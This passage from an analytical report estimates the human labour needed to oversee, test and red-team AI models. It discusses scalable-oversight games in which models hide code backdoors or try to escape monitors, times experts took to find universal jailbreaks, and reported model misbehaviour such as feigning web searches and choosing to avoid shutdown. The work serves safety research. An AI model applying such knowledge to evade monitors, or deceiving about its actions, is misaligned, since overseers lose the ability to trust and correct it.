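If s is 1, review time grows as fast as the tasks do, and the number of judgements would have to fall by 90% a year to keep total hours steady. If s is 0.5, review time grows about threefold a year, and the number of judgements would have to fall by about two-thirds. If s is 0, longer tasks take no longer to check. A reviewer with a good set of tests may be able to check 27 hours of programming in minutes, whereas one judging a research plan may need to redo much of the thinking. A developer can estimate s for its own work by timing reviewers on tasks of different lengths.

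The time horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

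Tenfold increases in the horizon also aren't equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A developer who plotted review costs against the horizon while models were improving from three minutes to 30 would have a poor guide to review costs at longer horizons.

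Work inside companies also differs from test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Someone planning a review budget from METR's chart alone could badly overestimate how long the work reviewers see will be.

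METR has also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and the results show why people are still needed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

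Newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rate as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This improvement may make the reviewers' job harder, because they can reject a bad design at the first serious flaw but have to read a borderline one to the end. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may lack a reliable measure of capability on the work that takes the most human time.

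### Whether reviewers still catch the mistakes

Longer reviews are worth paying for only if they produce better verdicts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with non-specialists checking answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model now far behind the best. The participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

In one experiment, researchers gave 192 people difficult questions on which the model was right 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides didn't help overall, although it did help on questions the model had got wrong. In another experiment, people checked long answers by doing research online, and some also had guidance from the model on how to check its claims. The guidance didn't help overall either. Both groups became more confident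 in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. So a developer can't use a reviewer's confidence to judge whether a review has been long enough.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) in which people and an AI assistant did better together than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. They may have asked more about the questions they found hardest, but the result doesn't suggest that cross-examining the model helped much. Recchia and colleagues think people may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

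Having reviewers correct a model's answers becomes less useful as the model improves. Suppose reviewers know the answers to 30% of the questions, both among those the model gets right and among those it gets wrong. If the model is right 75% of the time, the reviewers correct 7.5 answers in every 100. If it is right 95% of the time, they correct 1.5. If they spend the same time on each answer, each correction then takes five times as much reviewing time. The real increase would probably be larger, because people often don't know the answers to the questions that a strong model gets wrong.

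Recchia and colleagues describe two other discouraging results. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that when the AI was better than the person at a task, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Khan and colleagues had models of different strengths argue for an answer that might be right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with the stronger models, which made the judges less accurate.

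Lower reviewer accuracy can greatly increase the budget. Reviewers with accuracy a reduce the visible difference between two models to 2a − 1 times its true size, so the number of comparisons needed to detect it grows as 1/(2a − 1)². The table starts from 82%, the accuracy implied by the experts' agreement in GDPval, and assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Comparisons needed to tell two models apart (82% = 1) | Reviewers needed for a majority that is right about 92% of the time |
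|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1 | 3 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 11 |
| 60% | 10 | about 47 |
| 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

A fall from 82% to 70% would more than cancel out a halving of the number of judgements. Real panels will do worse than the figures in the last column if reviewers share gaps in knowledge or a tendency to trust the model.

Model judges can replace some human labels, but when the judge is no better than the model being tested, correcting its scores still takes at least half as many human labels as testing without a judge.

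### What specialists cost

The table also helps explain why developers pay specialists so much. One verdict from a reviewer who is right 82% of the time is about as useful for telling two models apart as ten verdicts from a reviewer who is right 60% of the time, so a specialist can be better value even at nearly ten times the price per verdict.

The 3,200 hours of test-taking cost upwards of $1 million, or more than $310 an hour. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues priced their comparisons of video clips at the US minimum wage, about $7 an hour. The gap shows how much more an hour of long professional tasks can cost than an hour of quick impressions, but it isn't a trend in the price of the same work, because the two jobs have little in common.

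Revenue figures give some idea of total spending. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures that The Information took from a financial document of Mercor, which supplies professionals to train and test AI models. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in the whole of 2025, and about 91% came from companies that build large general-purpose models. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

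Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, which would pay for 8.2 million hours of work at $50 an hour or 2.7 million at $150. Without the average rate, we can't calculate from the revenue how much labour developers bought, let alone how much they used for each model.

Mercor may also be growing because it has more customers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that large companies outside AI now buy the services Mercor first built for AI developers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports plans for an office in Asia to win more clients there, including Chinese developers. Foody argues that demand for specialist knowledge grows as models become more capable. Mercor has an interest in that being true, though investors have put another $750 million into the company at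 a valuation of $20 billion.

The price developers pay can also rise without the experts earning more. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects it to reach 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay were the only direct cost, an expert who earns $100 an hour would cost a client $149 an hour at a 33% margin and $227 at a 56% margin.

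But margins could also rise because Mercor sells more products that need less labour. In July Mercor, which earns most of its money from expert labour, announced that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that designs simulated software environments in which models can practise tasks. As 茄子 notes, some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some settings.

### When the overseer is weaker than the model

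At some point the difficulty may be that reviewers can't recognise good work at any price. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight succeeds or fails as the gap in capability grows. They treated it as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Language models played both parts. From the results, the researchers gave each model a rating for each part on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

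P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues proposed that a model's rating at any such game depends on its general capability. Below some minimum capability, the model can't play at all, and small improvements don't change its rating. Above that minimum, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, then levels off.

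They found this two-plateau curve in a simple counting game, in which two players take turns advancing a count and the first to say "21" wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the researchers measured the models' general capability by their Arena ratings. For four more realistic games, they used a statistical test to choose between a straight line and a line with a plateau, so the two-plateau curve is well supported only in the counting game.

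- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. More capable models were better at both parts, but improved faster as villagers.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers and a third picks the winner. On the main set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters.
- **Backdoor Code.** One model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. Attackers improved faster than defenders, mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Among the programs that did work, those by more capable models were no harder to catch.
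- **Wargames.** One model plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and another plays its monitor. More capable models were better monitors but no better at escaping.

The researchers then used the fitted lines to study a chain of oversight. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

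For example, suppose that at equal general capability the Guard's rating is 200 points higher than the Houdini's, and that each extra point of general capability adds one point to either player's rating. If the target is 500 points more capable than the first Guard, its rating in the game is 300 points higher than the Guard's, and direct oversight works 15% of the time. Adding one model in between splits the gap into two steps of 250 points. The Guard is then only 50 points behind at each step and wins 43% of the time, or 18% over both. With three steps, the Guard wins each one 55% of the time, but the overall chance falls to 16%. Two steps are best here because shorter steps are easier, but each extra step adds another chance to fail.

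Engels and colleagues calculated how often the best chain of overseers would succeed in their games when the target was 400 points more capable than the first overseer. On Arena, a gap that large means people prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The predicted success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even the Debate rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

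These figures can't be turned into a human-oversight budget, because the formula has no term for the number of reviewers or their time, and no people took part in the games. Suppose each human reviewer has a 10% chance of finding a hidden flaw. If their chances are independent, 22 reviewers have a 90% chance of finding it between them. But if they all lack the knowledge to recognise the flaw, adding more reviewers doesn't help. A 10% success rate is consistent with both cases, so a forecaster would need to repeat the games with people and vary how many take part and how long they have.

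### More output than people can read

Stronger models produce much more work, so people would have more to check even if each piece took no longer. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out in their paper on comprehension audits that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it.

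Bodkin and colleagues also studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The amount of code grew, but human reviewers left fewer comments per line, and far fewer per line on code from automated accounts. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since better code needs fewer of them, but the decline is consistent with reviewers being unable to keep up.

Heavy use of AI may also make reviewers less capable. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well than those who did not, and were worse at reading and debugging code. If the same happens to people who review AI's work, their accuracy could fall even on tasks that have not become harder.

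Bodkin and colleagues propose checking people's understanding by sampling. Independent auditors would choose some pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without an AI's help. If 25% of all pieces would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, almost regardless of how much work there is in total. With meetings of at most 90 minutes, one of the limits they suggest, 17 audits every three months would take up to about 26 hours of meetings, plus the auditors' preparation. The time needed would not grow with the volume of output, but most of the output would still go unaudited.

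Bodkin and colleagues say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. There is more research on how the number of labels a model needs depends on its capability, but each study covers only part of the problem. Hernandez and colleagues varied the size of the model that was learning, as did Stiennon and colleagues, but neither study varied the difficulty of the material. Recchia and colleagues tested human reviewers, but only on answers from one model. Engels and colleagues varied the capability of both the overseer and the model being overseen, but used no human reviewers. None of the four studies measured how much human labour it takes to bring models of increasing capability to the same target.

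A developer could measure how review time and accuracy change with capability by having the same specialists compare 200 pairs of answers from each of four models, including some pairs where the better answer is already known. At two hours a comparison and $150 an hour, this would cost $240,000. It would not show how many comparisons each model needs for training. To measure that, the developer would have to train every model on several different amounts of data and test each version against the same target.

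## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Suppose a tester sends a model n independent queries and sees no failures. If each query has a chance p of producing one, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate still allowed is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

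When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For a model, 3,000 tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses.

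The same rule gives the number of clean tests needed to rule out a given failure rate. The last column of the table assumes that a person judges every answer and spends a minute on each.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Human reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 500,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 50 million hours |

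*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some uses need a model to be right 99.999% of the time, which corresponds to the second row. It also argues that measuring such a low failure rate precisely by plain sampling takes too much computing to be practical. Even failures as rare as those in the last row can matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion users run agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure will still happen many times.

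A real test plan needs more tests than this, because a model that meets the limit can still fail a test. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is half that, 78% of 3,000-test runs will contain at least one failure. If the true rate is a tenth of the limit, 26% still will. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 tests to support the same conclusion.

The tests also have to be independent. If a tester writes 100 prompts and makes 30 slight variations of each, and the model treats all the variations alike, the 3,000 tests count as only 100. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%, not 0.1%.

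Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem earlier. If a fatal crash happens once in 100 million miles, test cars have to drive 300 million miles without one to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take almost 14 years to drive that far. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that test-driving alone was not a practical way to show that the cars were safe, because clear statistical evidence would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

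### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't record how close a query came to failing. A query that produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts and one that does so once in a trillion will probably both pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use near misses like the first to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

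Their method starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that one given query produces a specified bad output when the model is sampled once. It has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the same distribution as the queries that users will send.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p. The tester can sample many answers and count the bad ones. If the bad output is one particular sentence, the tester can calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words.
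3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Higher scores mean greater risk.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score higher than ψ.
5. Set S to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

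Step 4 relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the maximum of their scores follows the Gumbel type, which makes the plot of log S against ψ a straight line at the high end.

The line describes a power law, so −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a pilot, the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and under the power law it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in n.

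| Queries | −log p for the worst query | Its chance of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |

With the double logarithm, the forecast can approach 100% but never pass it. The chance rose tenfold between the first two rows, and a simpler forecast that kept multiplying by ten would give 100% at a million queries and an impossible 1,000% at 10 million.

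The forecast is sensitive to errors in the pilot. If the top-0.1% figure had been 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.6%, and if it had been 0.2%, about 6%. A twofold error in one measurement therefore changes the forecast by a factor of three or more, although fitting ten points instead of two should reduce this effect somewhat.

Besides the risk of the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a bad output, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

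### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, to draw out information on making or handling it. They used pilots of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They compared their method, which draws a line through the top ten scores, with a log-normal fit, which draws a bell curve through all of them.

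The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. With pilots of 900 queries and deployments of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3,000-fold on average. Many of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the target was one exact sentence and the average error in the probability itself was always under two percentage points. A thousandfold error may not matter to a developer if it is between one in a trillion and one in a billion, but it would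 matter between one in a million and one in a thousand.

The method did better in a more realistic test, in which an answer counted as bad if it contained a key piece of information anywhere. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. They looked at cases where no query in the pilot had more than a 50% chance of producing a bad answer but some query in the deployment did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

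Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary use, with no one trying to misuse the model. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the model's highest chance of choosing such an option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller when no pilot prompt had made the bad option the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most needed. In those cases the forecasts were off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal fit.

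The same forecasts can help divide a budget for automated red-teaming. In one experiment, a tester could spend the budget on attacks from a cheap model or on at most a tenth as many from a better one. The forecast correctly picked the model that would produce the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed more than a hundredfold, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

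None of these tests extended a forecast by more than three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would mean extending it by six, and nobody can check such a forecast in advance without running nearly the full deployment. The tests also drew pilot and deployment queries from the same distribution, and the attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. A real attacker who finds a query that nearly works will try variations of it, so the worst query in deployment could be much more dangerous than the worst of the same number of independent queries.

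### When the pilot misses a kind of failure

Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a trick that reliably breaks the model. A pilot of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. If the pilot contains none, the line through its ten highest scores describes only the other queries, and extending it won't predict the failures the trick causes.

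Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show mathematically how this and two other sources of error affect Jones and colleagues' method:

- **Chance.** The pilot's ten highest scores vary from sample to sample. With the usual way of plotting them, the fitted line tends to give forecasts that are too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates than overestimates.
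- **Shape.** The true curve may bend away from the line. The forecast will be too low if the scores rise faster than the line and too high if they level off.
- **Missing kinds of input.** If the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the pilot lacks, the forecast will be too low.

A test of the forecasts used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The risk was the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

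These pilots had only 44 prompts, fewer than in Jones and colleagues' tests, which probably made the errors larger. In another experiment, with pilots of 5,000 and deployments of 50,000, the average forecast was too high on four of five measures, including one similar to the offensive-word measure. So a developer can't rely on forecasts to err on the safe side, and can't correct them all by multiplying by the same number.

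The tests of the eleven models also show that the method's accuracy on one model is a poor guide to its accuracy on a larger, stronger one. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the forecast was too low by a factor of 55 for the smallest, 5 for the one with a billion parameters and 246 for the largest.

No formula can recover information about rare queries that the pilot doesn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small pilot and a large mock deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the highest risks in the mock deployment. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely.

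An accurate forecast does not by itself make a model safe. In a version of the password game without safeguards, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks changes that would directly raise a prompt's risk. Even so, the first attempts on WildChat prompts ruined the models' ability to reply normally. A gentler version left replies almost unchanged. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts and cut the squared error about threefold overall. But it needs a large set of scored prompts for training, so it saves tests mainly for developers who make many forecasts of the same kind.

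### Making failures more common

Another approach is to test a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the difference. This is called importance sampling. Each bad answer from the altered model counts with the weight

weight = probability of the answer under the real model ÷ probability under the altered model

Suppose the altered model gives 100 bad answers in 500 attempts, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each bad answer then has a weight of 0.0005, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model, the tester would have a 5% chance of seeing any failures.

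The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the altered model by shifting the original's internal activity in an unsafe direction. On tests of misuse and misalignment, it matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to the paper, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. That probability is the failure rate for a single query, so a developer still has to decide which queries to test.

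Importance sampling has a version of the missing-input problem. If the altered model almost never produces a kind of failure that the real model does, the estimate will usually leave that kind out. When such a failure does appear, its weight is huge and the estimate jumps. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a forum post, describes a related method that blends a model with an unsafe one. A commenter on the post gives an example in which the unsafe model always insults people with one word and the real model sometimes uses another. Blending the two makes only the first insult more common, so extrapolating back from the blend would miss the second.

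In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the real model, not an altered one. They examine its answers while they are still incomplete and spend more of the sampling budget on continuing those whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming.

How researchers score these methods also matters. Jones and colleagues use an average error that treats an estimate ten times too low the same as one ten times too high, and that becomes infinite when a method estimates zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets the tester penalise underestimates more heavily.

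### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI forecasts failure rates more directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. Automatic graders then count the bad replies, and the forecast is the share of new replies that are bad. After release, the same graders measure the rate in real use.

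The method predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across this and earlier releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

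Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was not better. They did better on the kinds whose rates changed by at least half, where they were closer for 8 of 11.

This method measures rates instead of extrapolating them, so the rule of three still limits it. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the upper limit at about 0.0004%, but they claimed a higher limit of 0.003%. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. To be confident that each kind would appear at least ten times, they needed an expected number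 of about 20 appearances, whereas the rule of three needs only 3. Under these assumptions, an audit that can miss isolated cases needs almost seven times as many replies to support the same limit.

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the bias. They cite Jones and colleagues' work as one possible method.

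### The work left for people

Automatic grading makes large tests practical, since nobody could read three million answers for each new model. But people still have to define the bad behaviour and check that the grader detects it.

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues used one target sentence and one keyword for each of the 19 substances. The sentence is easy to score, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. The keyword allows for different wordings, but an answer can contain it without being useful to an attacker. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures by multiplying the measured rate by the expected number of queries, and repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any answer that isn't a refusal,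 and the broadest adds gibberish. If a broader definition triples the measured rate, it also triples the forecast, even though the model hasn't changed.

An imperfect grader also weakens the evidence from a clean run. If it catches a share s of real failures, the upper limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

With a grader that catches 80% of failures, three million clean tests rule out failure rates above 1.25 in a million instead of 1 in a million. The developer therefore needs to know s, the share of failures the grader catches, but can't measure it by having people check a random sample of the answers that passed. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, up to 0.1% of the passing answers could still be failures, which is a thousand times the limit the developer wanted to establish.

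Testing the grader on answers that people have already confirmed as failures takes far fewer readings. By the rule of three, a grader that catches 60 out of 60 misses at most 5% of failures like those. If three reviewers each spend ten minutes confirming each answer, that takes 30 hours for one kind of failure, or 600 hours for 20 kinds, regardless of the number of tests.

The time needed to check false alarms grows with the number of tests. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a run of three million tests produces about 300 false alarms, which one reviewer could check in 50 hours at ten minutes each. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, checking takes 500 hours. For 20 kinds of failure with separate graders, the totals are 1,000 and 10,000 hours. A pilot can measure the false-alarm rate fairly easily because harmless answers are plentiful.

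Confirmed failures are much harder to get. If a model fails once in a million queries, random testing would take about 60 million queries to produce 60 failures, so someone has to cause them on purpose, either by altering the model or by paying red-teamers to attack it. A grader that catches all 60 may still miss a kind of failure that neither method has produced.

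## Can hours of expert red-teaming be predicted?

The clearest public measurement of red-teaming effort comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It compares how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for each of two unnamed leading models released six months apart. This took 10 minutes for the first model and over seven hours for the second, roughly forty times as long.

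Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, and both ended when the expert had an attack that made the model comply with most of them. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the tests had similar endpoints, but the models and their safeguards differed. The expert only had to apply an already public weakness to the first model, but needed a new attack for the second.

### What a budget based on the first model would have missed

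If a developer had planned the second test from the first and allowed ten times as long, the expert would have had 100 minutes and would have stopped more than five hours too early, with nothing to report. Too little red-teaming makes a model look safer than it is, whereas a shortage of labels shows up in the model's score.

The developer might also have hired the wrong person, since someone who can apply known attacks can't necessarily invent one.

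Two tests are a tiny pilot, though, and search times depend heavily on luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, a single seven-hour search is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours. Under the same assumption, the true ratio between the two models' average search times could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 1,600. The real range is probably narrower, because looking up a known weakness involves little luck. Even if the true average were exactly seven hours, a developer would need to allow 16 hours for a 90% chance of finding such a failure.

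A second fortyfold rise would have put the next model at around 290 hours. The institute warns readers not to treat its report as a forecast. Its 2026 results, which are for cybersecurity instead of biology, are far from 290 hours.

### Hours reported since

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the six hours apply to an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

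OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, a few months later, went through several rounds of testing and repair. The institute found universal jailbreaks in the cybersecurity domain in every round, often within hours, and expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and verdicts as they worked. Real attackers can't, so they would probably need longer.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. If each had two people working full time for four weeks, the total would be about 1,300 hours; with ten people each, it would be 6,400. Labour is hard to estimate from a campaign's length alone, so a developer that wants to learn from such a campaign has to record the hours worked.

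Anthropic describes difficulty even more vaguely. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which a planner can't convert into hours.

Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the failures they find, produce much larger figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a prototype of Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and answers. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that met the programme's standard. Anthropic then put a revised version online as a public challenge. In an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two results are reasonably consistent, since 3,000 hours without a success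 are compatible with a rate of up to about one per 1,000 hours.

But these hours aren't comparable with the institute's. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red-teaming team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team also worked with Anthropic on these classifiers and found a number of attacks. An hour from a practised specialist can be worth hundreds of hours from a crowd of mixed ability, so anyone forecasting in "red-teaming hours" has to specify whose hours they mean.

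A forecast of red-teaming hours also needs a definition of success. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, but that Anthropic concluded some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Whether the researcher's hours produced a successful attack depends on the definition used.

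A draft severity scale from Anthropic rates how easily an attacker could obtain a jailbreak. An attack that is already public gets the highest rating, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. An attack can also get zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, even if they found it quickly. A low rating therefore helps in judging danger but doesn't show how much work the attack took to find.

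### Differences between models on sale at the same time

Davies gives times for different kinds of request and for models from different developers. The table sets them beside the fortyfold change.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Model (released six months apart, biological misuse) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Kind of request (same model) | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
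| Developer (recent models, biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

So the kind of request alone can change the time thirtyfold, almost as much as switching between the two models does. A developer that measured five hours for biological misuse and budgeted the same for each of ten other subjects might set aside 50 hours for work that takes less than two. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and the figures are rounded results from a single team.

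Automated tests show an even wider spread. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

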